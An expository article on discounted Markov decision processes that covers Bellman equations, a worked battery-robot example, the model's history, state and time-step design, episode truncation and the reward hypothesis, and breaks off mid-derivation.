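# Discounted Markov decision processes: specifying, solving and explaining agents that act over time

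## The parts of a discounted Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. At each step the agent observes the world's state and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In a discounted MDP, a reward loses a fixed share of its weight for every step the agent waits for it. The agent's task is to make the weighted sum of its rewards as large as possible on average.

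Mathematicians and operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s and early 1960s for problems like deciding when to replace a worn machine. It is now the standard way to state what a planning or learning program should do, such as steer a robot through a building or decide how much stock a shop should order. Explanations of why such a program did one thing and not another usually draw on quantities that the model defines: how good a state is, how good an action is, and how often the agent can expect to be in a given state. These quantities have exact meanings, but some are easy to misread.

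### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A state is a description of the world at one moment, and S is the set of all states. An action is something the agent can do, and A is the set of actions, or A(s) where the options differ from state to state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world will be in state s′ at the next step if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, completes the model. Jamieson's *CSE 542*, a University of Washington course on the statistics of reinforcement learning, also lists a distribution μ over starting states, which is useful for giving the agent a single score instead of one per state.

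The probability P(s′ | s, a) depends only on the current state s and action a, so once these are known, earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state s′. This is called the Markov property.

A toy example will do for most purposes. A delivery robot has a battery that is either charged or low, and these are its only two states. In each state it can work or go to its dock:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
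|---|---|---|---|
| charged | deliver | 2 | charged or low, probability 0.5 each |
| charged | dock | 0 | charged |
| low | deliver slowly | 1 | low |
| low | dock | 0 | charged |

Unrealistically, the robot can keep delivering slowly on a low battery forever, but this gives it a real choice in the low state. Slow delivery earns a guaranteed reward of 1 now, while docking earns nothing now but offers a chance of higher rewards later.

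Realistic problems have the same parts. In Jamieson's inventory example, the state is the stock level, the action is how much to order, and the reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the order. The randomness comes from customers. Eilon Solan's textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* describes a country whose technology is high, medium or low and which must decide each year how much to invest. High technology yields 10 billion dollars a year. A country at that level can spend 2 billion and be sure of staying there, or spend half a billion and drop to medium with probability 3/4. The rewards are 8 and 9.5 billion, so an agent that considered only the immediate reward r would always choose the smaller investment, even though it puts later rewards at risk.

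### Return, policy and value

The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given step onward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the robot's delivery reward of 2 counts for 2 if it comes now, 1.8 if it comes one step later and 1.62 if it comes two steps later. The return is an infinite sum, but it stays finite. If no reward is larger than R, the return is at most R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1−γ), which for the robot is 2/0.1 = 20. Jamieson's slides assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound there is 1/(1−γ). What γ represents is a modelling choice that doesn't affect the definitions.

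A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the whole history of states and actions so far to a probability for each available action. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, not on the earlier history or the date, so it can be written π(a | s), the probability of taking a in s. If it also never randomises, it is a list with one action per state. Multiplying the number of actions in each state gives the number of such lists, which is 2 × 2 = 4 for the robot and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for Solan's country.

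The state value V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes a, and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s, policy π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, policy π afterwards]

E denotes the average over the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. The action a in Q need not be one that π would ever choose, so Q can be used to compare following π with departing from it for a single step.

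Reward and value are different, but people often confuse them, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls. For example, docking on a low battery has a reward of zero, but its value depends on what the robot does with the charge.

### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

Nobody can add up infinitely many future rewards one at a time. The way round this is to notice that the return contains a smaller copy of itself:

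Gₜ = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …) = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Now fix a stationary policy π, suppose the agent takes a in s, and average both sides. The reward now is r(s, a). To average the remainder, sort the possible futures by the next state s′. Once the world is in s′, the Markov property makes s and a irrelevant to what the world does next, and a stationary policy ignores them as well. So the expected return from that point is V^π(s′), whatever came before, and

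Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The value of the state is then the average of its action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation for π, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solan's derivation in *Markov Decision Problems* starts with general policies and shows where stationarity is used. Under a general policy, the expected payoff after the first move must be labeled with the first state and action, because the agent's later behavior might depend on them. A stationary policy doesn't need this label, so the same unknown V^π appears on both sides of the equation.

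For the robot that never docks, two simple equations replace the infinite sum of discounted rewards. On a low battery the robot delivers slowly for ever, so V(low) = 1 + 0.9 V(low), which gives V(low) = 10. On a full battery it delivers, and V(charged) = 2 + 0.9 (0.5 V(charged) + 0.5 × 10), which gives V(charged) = 6.5/0.55 ≈ 11.82.

With more states there are more lines, one per state, and they are all linear. In matrix form V^π = r^π + γP^πV^π, where r^π lists the expected reward in each state under the policy and P^π lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Solving for the values gives

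V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π

with I the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. Multiplying a list of numbers by P^π replaces each entry with an average of entries, which cannot make the largest one any larger in size, and γ then shrinks it. So no nonzero list x can equal γP^πx, and the equations have exactly one solution. This is Jamieson's proof in words, and it fails at γ = 1.

### The Bellman optimality equation

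So far we have taken the policy as given, but the aim is usually to find the best one. Let V∗(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s, including policies that randomise or depend on the whole past, and let Q∗(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking a in s.

Suppose the agent takes a and lands in s′. Rewards and transitions from there on depend on s′ and not on the route, so the agent faces the original problem again, started at s′ and one step late. The best it can do is worth γV∗(s′) as seen from the start. Therefore

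Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

Only the opening action is left to choose. Tossing a coin between actions yields an average of their Q∗ values, and an average is never larger than the largest thing in it. So the agent loses nothing by taking the best action outright:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It differs from the equation for a fixed policy only in taking a maximum over actions instead of the average under π. A policy that always picks an action with the largest Q∗ in the current state is optimal from every starting state, and it is stationary because the comparison depends only on the current state.

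The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so inverting a matrix no longer solves them directly. For a problem as small as the robot one can guess which action wins in each state, solve the linear equations that follow, and check the guess. Guess that the robot should deliver when charged and dock when low. Then V(low) = 0.9 V(charged), and

V(charged) = 2 + 0.9 (0.5 V(charged) + 0.5 × 0.9 V(charged)) = 2 + 0.855 V(charged)

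so V(charged) = 2/0.145 = 13.79 and V(low) = 12.41. Now compare the actions. For a charged robot, delivering is worth 2 + 0.9 (0.5 × 13.79 + 0.5 × 12.41) = 13.79, while docking is worth 0.9 × 13.79 = 12.41. For a robot on a low battery, docking is worth 0.9 × 13.79 = 12.41 and slow delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 12.17. The guessed action wins in both states, so these values satisfy the optimality equation. Only the optimal values can satisfy it, as Jamieson's slides also prove, so the check settles the matter.

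With only four deterministic stationary policies it is easy to look at the competition as well:

| Policy | V(charged) | V(low) |
|---|---|---|
| deliver when charged, dock when low | 13.79 | 12.41 |
| deliver when charged, deliver slowly when low | 11.82 | 10.00 |
| dock when charged, deliver slowly when low | 0 | 10.00 |
| dock in both states | 0 | 0 |

The top row is best in both columns, so we don't have to accept a worse outcome from one starting state to get a better one from the other.

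The figure 12.17 is Q∗(low, slow delivery), the value of making one slow delivery and then acting optimally, which means docking at the next step. A robot that keeps delivering slowly has a value of 10. Compared with docking immediately, one slow delivery lowers the value by 0.24, while continuing to deliver slowly lowers it by 2.41. The answer to "what if it just kept working?" is therefore 10 instead of 12.41, not 12.17 instead of 12.41.

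Conventions also vary between textbooks. In *Markov Decision Problems*, Solan's discount factor is λ = 1 − γ, so a value of 0.1 there corresponds to 0.9 here, and a lower value gives the future more weight. The chapter also multiplies every return by λ, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth exactly 1. This scaling changes the value of a charged robot from 13.79 to 1.379 but doesn't change the best policy.

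### Discounted occupancy

Values compress a whole future into one number. It's often more informative to know where the agent will spend that future. The discounted occupancy of a state is the expected number of visits to it, with a visit at step t counting for γᵗ. For a start in s and a policy π, the occupancy of a state x is

d(x) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = x | s₀ = s, π)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

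Suppose the robot starts with a low battery and follows the best policy. Step 0 adds 1 to the count for low. At step 1 the robot is certain to be charged, which adds 0.9 to the count for charged. At step 2 the two states are equally likely, so the weight of 0.81 adds 0.405 to each count. At step 3 the robot is charged with probability 0.75, so three quarters of the weight of 0.729 goes to charged and the rest to low. Over all steps, the totals converge to 6.21 discounted visits to charged and 3.79 to low.

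A shorter method uses a recursion, as the Bellman equation does. Every visit to low after the start comes from a charged robot whose battery ran down, so d(low) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 d(charged). Every visit to charged follows either a delivery that left the battery full or a spell at the dock, so d(charged) = 0.9 (0.5 d(charged) + d(low)). Solving these two equations gives the same occupancies as before. They add up to 10 because the robot is always in exactly one state, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1−γ).

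The value of a starting state is the sum of each state's occupancy times the reward for what the robot does there. The robot earns 2 per visit to charged and nothing per visit to low, so V(low) = 2 × 6.207 = 12.41. This identity holds for every policy and explains the matrix formula above. The inverse (I − γP^π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, in which the term γᵗ(P^π)ᵗ holds the discounted probabilities of being in each state after t steps. Each row of the inverse therefore lists the occupancies for one starting state. With charged listed first, the robot's row is (6.21, 3.79) for a low start and (6.90, 3.10) for a charged start.

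When a policy randomises, or when the reward depends more on the action than on the state, it is better to count state-action pairs. A pair's occupancy is the state's occupancy times the probability that the policy picks the action in that state. The robot's best policy has one action per state, so its 6.21 visits to charged are also 6.21 deliveries.

Occupancy also explains why a habit of slow delivery loses ten times as much as a single slow delivery. A robot that never docks repeats the loss of 0.2414 at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 10.

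Over a long run the robot is charged two thirds of the time, wherever it starts. Dividing 6.21 by 10 gives 62% instead because the result is a discounted share, which gives more weight to the early steps and therefore to the starting state. From a full battery, the same calculation gives 69%.

### Where the model came from

The oldest version of these equations has two players and no discount factor. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, considered two opponents who move through a finite set of positions. In each position, both choose a move at the same time, one pays the other, and the pair of moves determines the probabilities of the next position. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. To keep the total payments finite, Shapley assumed that play has a positive chance of stopping at every step.

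Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the argument in more modern notation. If s is the smallest stopping probability and M the largest payment, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. This is the bound R/(1−γ) from above, with 1−s in place of γ. The value of each position satisfies an equation that adds the immediate payment to the expected value of the next position. Shapley proved that this system of equations has exactly one solution and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. If only one player has choices, the equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation. In such a game with s = 0.1 throughout, the robot's 6.21 would be the undiscounted expected number of visits before play ends.

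People took a while to connect the two literatures. The 1966 paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* observed that a stochastic game that never stops becomes a Markovian decision process if one of the players is a dummy.

The name comes from Richard Bellman, who had got there by another road. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, had set out a general approach to decisions made in stages, built on state variables and on what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the opening decision was, the later ones must be the best ones for the state it led to. The derivation of the optimality equation above uses exactly this principle. Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, applied it to a factory machine that can turn out good items, turn out defective ones or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. The state records how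 many items the machine has produced since somebody last examined each possible source of trouble. At every stage the operator can carry on, inspect or replace parts. Bellman's recurrence was

f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + Σⱼ a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j) ]

where f_N(i) is the best total from state i with N stages to go, q is the decision, b is the immediate reward and a holds the transition probabilities. In the machine problem b is a cost, so there the maximum becomes a minimum. Apart from the letters this is the optimality equation, except that it counts down a number of stages and does not discount. What interested Bellman was the long run. The paper's main theorem is that, if every transition has a positive probability under every decision, the best total grows in proportion to N at the same rate from every starting state.

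Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) made the model practical to compute with. One of its examples, which a University of Texas page reproduces, is a taxi driver who works three towns. In two of them, the driver can cruise for passengers, queue at a cab stand or wait for a radio call. The other town has no radio service, so the driver can only cruise or queue there. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 deterministic stationary policies, already tedious to compare by hand.

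David Blackwell's *Discrete dynamic programming* (1962) gives the definition in its present form. Once a day, say, someone observes the state of a system and chooses an action. The state and action together determine an immediate income and the probabilities of the next state. A unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ, with β below 1. The modern definition differs only in writing γ for β and calling income "reward". Blackwell credited Howard with solving the discounted problem. He called the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" and studied it by letting β approach 1. A 1965 paper then gave the general result that the discounted problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

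Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, adopted the model from the late 1980s on and still uses it. Bista's book introduces MDPs in its second chapter and uses the symbols s, a, r, π, V, Q and γ through to its chapters on training language models from human feedback and on reasoning models. The book changes the notation slightly, using s for "a state or observation". Shapley's players and Blackwell's decision maker knew the state, but a program that has only a camera image may not.

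### Planning and learning

A planning agent has a model of its world, either the transition probabilities and rewards or a simulator that follows them, and calculates what to do. The robot in this section is a planning agent because it could find the best policy from the table of its four options without making a delivery. Jamieson describes the difficulty in such cases as purely computational. Finding the shortest route on a map is a planning problem. So is chess, since the rules determine the exact next position for any move, though the number of positions makes the calculation enormous.

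A learning agent doesn't know some or all of P and r and has to learn them from experience. Jamieson's examples are a doctor who does not know how a patient's condition will develop under drug A or drug B, and a shop that does not know the true demand for its goods. Each observation requires treating a real patient or going through a real week of sales, so what matters is not only computation time but also how many interactions the agent needs before its policy is nearly as good as the best one.

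Planning and learning overlap, since a learning agent can estimate a model from its experience and then plan with the estimate. Suppose the robot does not know how often a delivery drains its battery. After a hundred deliveries on a full charge, its estimate of the chance of staying charged could easily be off by 0.05, and occasionally by 0.1. If the true chance is 0.5 and the robot estimates 0.6, it will compute V(charged) as 14.71 instead of 13.79. If it estimates 0.4, it will compute 12.99. In both cases it will still find that it should deliver when charged and dock when low. A learning agent can therefore have the right policy even when its values are wrong, and a person who sees only its behaviour will not be able to detect the error.

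## Choosing the states, actions and time step

The delivery robot's table came ready-made, but in a real project a designer has to decide what counts as a state, what counts as an action and how long a step lasts. The designer can't detect bad choices by solving the Bellman equations, because the resulting values look exact whether the choices are good or bad.

### What belongs in the state

One workable way to choose the state is to work backwards from the reward. The designer lists whatever affects the reward, then whatever affects how those things change, and stops when adding more wouldn't improve the predictions. For example, a shop's state would include its stock level. If orders take two days to arrive, it would also include the orders already on their way, since they change tomorrow's stock.

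A designer can easily leave something out of the state because no sensor measures it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can see the same image while moving at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different next images.

The choice of coordinates can also affect how reliably an agent learns. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) simulated an engine in which waves of burning fuel travel round a ring-shaped chamber. The wave pattern can take about 25 times as long to change substantially as a wave takes to circle the chamber once. When the researchers described the chamber in coordinates that moved with the waves, the pattern looked almost still, and their controllers learned more reliably.

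Actions can also be coarse or fine. "Deliver" could be one action or a thousand commands to the wheels. With one big action, the robot has fewer decisions to make, but it can't switch to another action halfway down the corridor.

### When "low" means two things

Suppose one robot in five has a worn-out battery that no longer takes a charge. The robot can still deliver slowly, but docking leaves its battery low. The display reads "low" for both a worn battery and a good one that needs charging. The designer, who doesn't know about the worn batteries, sends every low robot to its dock once, finds that 80% come back charged, and enters 0.8 in the table as the probability that docking charges a low battery. With γ = 0.9, docking on a low battery now has a value of 11.34 and slow delivery has a value of 11.20, so the policy is still to dock.

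A robot with a worn battery therefore keeps docking, stays low and never earns anything. The robots with good batteries get 12.41 from a low start, so the fleet averages 0.8 × 12.41 = 9.93. This is well below the predicted 11.34, and even below the 10 that every robot would get by never docking. The prediction is too high because the model gives each docking attempt a fresh 80% chance of success, when a robot that fails once will fail every time.

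A better rule is to dock once and switch to slow delivery if the battery is still low. This averages 0.8 × 12.41 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 11.73, but the robot has to remember whether it just docked. A robot without memory that tosses a fair coin whenever the display reads "low" averages 10.4, which beats both always docking and never docking. Randomising can't improve on the best policy in a true MDP, but it helps here because it gets worn robots away from the dock.

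### Testing whether a state is Markov

One way to test for the Markov property is to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then check whether adding earlier steps to the inputs improves predictions on fresh data. In the fleet, docking succeeds 80% of the time overall, but never for a robot that tried to dock one step earlier and is still low. Knowing the history therefore improves the prediction, so "low" is not a complete state. The designer can't detect this from their own data, because each robot in it tried to dock only once.

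*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns this idea into a score between 0 and 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The method then fits a linear model to the forest's errors twice, first using only the current step and then adding two earlier steps. The score is the share of the squared error that the earlier steps remove.

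Mysore tested it on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Hiding the two velocities from the agent raised the score from 0 to 0.42. A policy given only the current positions earned 43 points out of 500, while one given the last three sets of positions earned all 500. With the same velocities missing, however, the score was only 0.002 when the data came from an untrained agent that moved at random. The score was even less reliable in a second experiment, where Mysore added sensor noise that carried over from one step to the next. In 8 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score fell as the carry-over grew, because the forest had fitted the noise. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is complete.

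Shi, Wan and colleagues built a statistical test of whether a state is Markov in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020). One model uses the present to predict the next observation, and another uses it to predict the previous one. If the state is Markov, the errors of the two models are unrelated. The designer starts with one observation as the state and adds earlier ones until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the state is Markov.

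Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state held hourly blood glucose, meals and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected states with one, two and three hours of history and accepted four. The estimated value of the resulting policy was −90.8 with one hour, −52.6 with four and −59.6 with ten, so too much history also lowered the value somewhat. But two hours scored better than three, and there were only six patients, so it seems safer to conclude that one hour is too little than that four is exactly right.

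### Three repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to measure the missing variable and add it to the state. With battery age included, the robot docks when its battery is good and delivers slowly when the battery is worn. This requires a sensor and a larger model. Every yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so twenty of them give more than a million. A full table of transition probabilities has an entry for each pair of states, so it would need over a trillion entries per action. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A learning agent also needs more experience, because it has to try actions in all those states or guess from similar ones.

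If the missing variable can't be measured, the designer can use a stack of recent observations and actions as the state. One earlier step is enough for the fleet, since "low, docked, still low" identifies a worn battery. Shi and colleagues prove that if the next observation depends only on the last k steps, using a stack of k steps as the state gives an exact MDP, and some policy that depends only on the stack is optimal. The number of possible stacks grows quickly with their length. With two display readings and two actions, a stack of one, two, three or four readings has 2, 8, 32 or 128 possible values.

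Sometimes no stack of recent observations is long enough. Shi and colleagues tested their method on a standard puzzle of this kind, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 70%. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives +10, so the expected reward for opening a door is positive only if the agent is more than 91% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. If the agent starts at 50%, one noise takes it to 70%, two that agree to 84% and three to 93%. Its certainty depends on how many more noises it has heard from one side than from the other, and a lead of three can build up over three noises or over thirty-one.

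The general repair is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It assumes that an ordinary MDP runs underneath, but the agent sees only an observation o, whose probability O(o | s′, a) depends on the hidden state s′ and the last action. The agent keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

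The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose good batteries also fail to charge one time in ten, because of a loose contact. A low robot that starts with a 20% belief in a worn battery should raise that belief to 71% after one failed docking and to 96% after two. The belief contains everything useful in the history, so it is a Markov state, and the Bellman equations apply to it.

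Using the belief as the state makes the problem much harder to solve. Even with two hidden states, the probability assigned to one of them can be any number between 0 and 1, so a finite table can't list every possible belief. The designer must also know how the hidden state produces observations. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, and larger ones need approximations.

### The time step and the discount factor

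How strongly a discount factor discounts future rewards depends on how long a step is. If γ is the factor for one second and a step lasts δt seconds, the factor per step should be γ^δt. For example, a factor of 0.9 per second becomes 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.990 per tenth of a second. Rewards that build up over time also need to be multiplied by δt, so a robot that receives a reward of 1 per second receives 0.1 per tenth of a second.

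Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe what happens if the designer shortens the time step but forgets to adjust γ. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), stays at ten steps, but those steps now last one second in total instead of ten seconds. A reward one second away keeps only 0.9^10 = 35% of its weight. If each of the robot's actions still takes a second, docking on a low battery is now worth 0.96 and slow delivery 1.54, so the robot never docks.

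Even with correct rescaling, short time steps make it harder to tell from Q values which action is better. An action that lasts a tenth of a second hardly changes the future, so the Q values of all actions in a state move closer together as steps get shorter. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap between Q and V shrinks in proportion to δt, and that in the limit Q no longer depends on the action. A tiny difference in Q between two actions may therefore reflect only a short time step. A learner's errors don't shrink in proportion, and standard Q-learning methods failed in the paper's experiments when steps were small. Tallec and colleagues propose learning (Q − V)/δt instead, which preserves the ranking of actions.

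A smaller problem arises when comparing values across step lengths. The usual return gives the first reward its full weight, even if it arrives at the end of the step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward arriving then should have weight γ^δt. For a fixed step, this correction multiplies every return by the same number, so it changes no decision.

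Some agents do not act at regular time steps. A lift controller makes a decision when a passenger calls, and the next call may come two seconds later or forty. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes two ways to discount in this case. The controller can discount by elapsed time, multiplying the value of the next state by γ^N if N short intervals pass before the next decision, or it can discount once per decision, however long the wait. The second option is simpler, but it discounts a two-second delay and a forty-second delay equally.

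### Endings and time limits

Researchers usually train agents in episodes and restart after each one. An episode may end because something final has happened, such as the robot falling down the stairs, or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used software library for training environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation.

The difference between termination and truncation matters because many learning methods update the value of a state towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the episode terminated, the target should be r alone, because no more rewards follow. If it was truncated, the target should still include γV(s′), because the process would have continued after the cutoff.

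Delivering slowly for ever is worth 10 to a robot. If its trainer cuts episodes after ten steps and records each cut as a termination, one step in ten appears to have no future reward, and the learned value settles at V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, or 5.26. This mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. With three-step episodes, and cuts spread evenly over the states, the factor would be 0.6, and the robot would learn not to dock. The opposite mistake is to record a real termination as a cut, so that the value of a robot at the bottom of the stairs includes deliveries it will never make.

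In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. When they kept the future value where each episode was cut off, the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from this correction, especially for two simulated walkers that often reach the time limit.

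If the time limit is part of the task, the remaining time belongs in the state. Pardo and colleagues gave the hopper this information in a 300-step task that rewarded distance, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That policy is right for the 300-step task but would be bad if the hopper had to keep moving afterwards.

The same confusion can make a finished policy look worse than it is. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that keep retrying a task until they succeed or run out of time. Recordings don't show whether a timed-out attempt was hopeless or seconds from success, and scoring them all as failures underestimates the policy. The paper's method looks for states in timed-out attempts that resemble states in successful ones, and credits them with that success.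 This reduced the bias, but it depends on judging correctly which states are alike.

### Agents that never stop learning

So far we have assumed that a good enough state exists and that the designer can find it. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong starting point for an agent that is supposed to keep learning. If a fixed optimal policy exists, the agent can find it and stop learning. The usual methods also rely on the agent returning to earlier situations, either by restarting or by finding its own way back. The real world can't be restarted. It is also far larger than any agent's memory, so it will seem to keep changing unpredictably. Switching to a POMDP doesn't help, they say, because researchers make the same assumptions there.

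*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the argument to systems in use. If an agent can't represent the best policy but still receives rewards after its release, freezing it wastes information. The paper's best example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching program keeps learning from completed rides. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. The paper also cites Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code and updates its policy about every two hours. Its suggestions had a 28% higher acceptance rate, but it optimises a single-step reward, so it provides little evidence about long-run values.

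The paper's controlled test uses a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint. As friction rose over 250,000 steps, frozen copies of the policy fell behind the agent that kept learning. On a pendulum that didn't rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learning agent. The pendulum is a toy problem, and the paper acknowledges that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

In Bowling and Elelimy's alternative, the environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the entire sequence of past actions and observations, and no situation has to recur. The agent still compresses its history into a state of its own and acts on that, but this state need not be Markov. Since there may be no optimal policy to compare the agent with, they judge it by its regret. At each point in its actual history, they compare its expected discounted return over the next stretch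 with the return expected from there under some systematic change to its behavior, such as always following policy π. If the average shortfall goes to zero for every change on a chosen list, the agent is "hindsight rational".

This works without restarts, but it can't rank two agents, as Bowling and Elelimy admit, because each will have had a different history. An agent that ruins its prospects early on can also still score well, since the measure covers only how well it copes afterwards. Average reward isn't an easy substitute, because it can depend on the starting point when some mistakes are irreversible.

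The state can always be defined as everything that has happened so far. The past then adds no information, because the state already contains it, so the Bellman equations hold. But with two actions and two readings, the robot has 4ⁿ possible histories after n steps, about a trillion after twenty, and no history ever occurs twice. Each state still has a value, but the agent can't estimate it by averaging over repeated visits. It has to treat some histories as alike, as a language model must when its state is the text so far, and this brings back the problem of choosing a state.

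The pendulum shows the limits of the reply. Adding friction to the state makes the problem Markov again, but the friction keeps rising, so the agent keeps reaching states it has never seen. The critique therefore doesn't dispute the mathematics of MDPs, but it does undermine the hope that experience will cover the states that matter. That hope is reasonable in some settings, and Behdin and colleagues agree that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. When the environment keeps changing, learned values go out of date, and so do explanations that rely on them.

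## Writing the reward

After settling the states, actions and time step, the designer has to choose the rewards. The delivery robot gets 2 for a normal delivery, 1 for a slow one and 0 for docking. The people in the building want their parcels soon and would also like a quiet corridor, but they don't think of these preferences as numbers. It isn't obvious that one number per step can express both preferences, and a reward that looks sensible can still make the robot do something useless.

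### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

A designer's goal can be expressed as preferences instead of numbers. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as "charged, deliver, low, dock". A lottery gives each of several histories some probability. The goal is a preference between lotteries, and it doesn't refer to the environment. At each step, a policy produces a lottery over the histories so far. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, they always prefer the first policy's lottery.

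Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet these four conditions, they amount to maximising an expected value. In the table, A ≿ B means the designer likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B means the designer likes both equally, and pA + (1−p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

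| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | one with values that the designer can't compare |
| Transitivity | if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | one whose preferences go round in a circle |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for p strictly between 0 and 1 | a limit on average risk |
| Continuity | if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | safety that no gain can outweigh |

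Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes, but not to treat them as incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that happiness and justice, or even a walk on the beach and breakfast, can always be measured on a common scale. If they can't, a designer who writes a reward has to make up how much one is worth relative to the other.

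A committee's preferences can easily violate transitivity. Suppose three managers rank the robot's virtues as fast, quiet, cheap; quiet, cheap, fast; and cheap, fast, quiet. Majorities of two to one prefer fast to quiet, quiet to cheap, and cheap to fast, so no reward can represent the majority's preferences.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate, as in the Allais paradox. Many would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of a million too. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate matter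 from whether they can state their goals rationally. That seems fair for a designer with time to think, though some people stand by their Allais choices even after hearing the argument for Independence.

If a preference satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility u that assigns a number to each history so that the designer prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The amount by which each new step changes the utility of the history so far is a kind of reward. But that amount can depend on the whole history, whereas the reward in an MDP depends only on the current state and action.

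The fifth axiom closes the gap. Write t·A for the lottery A with an extra step t put in front of it. Temporal γ-indifference requires each step t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

This looks odd because it expresses the size of a preference using nothing but lotteries. In terms of utility it becomes

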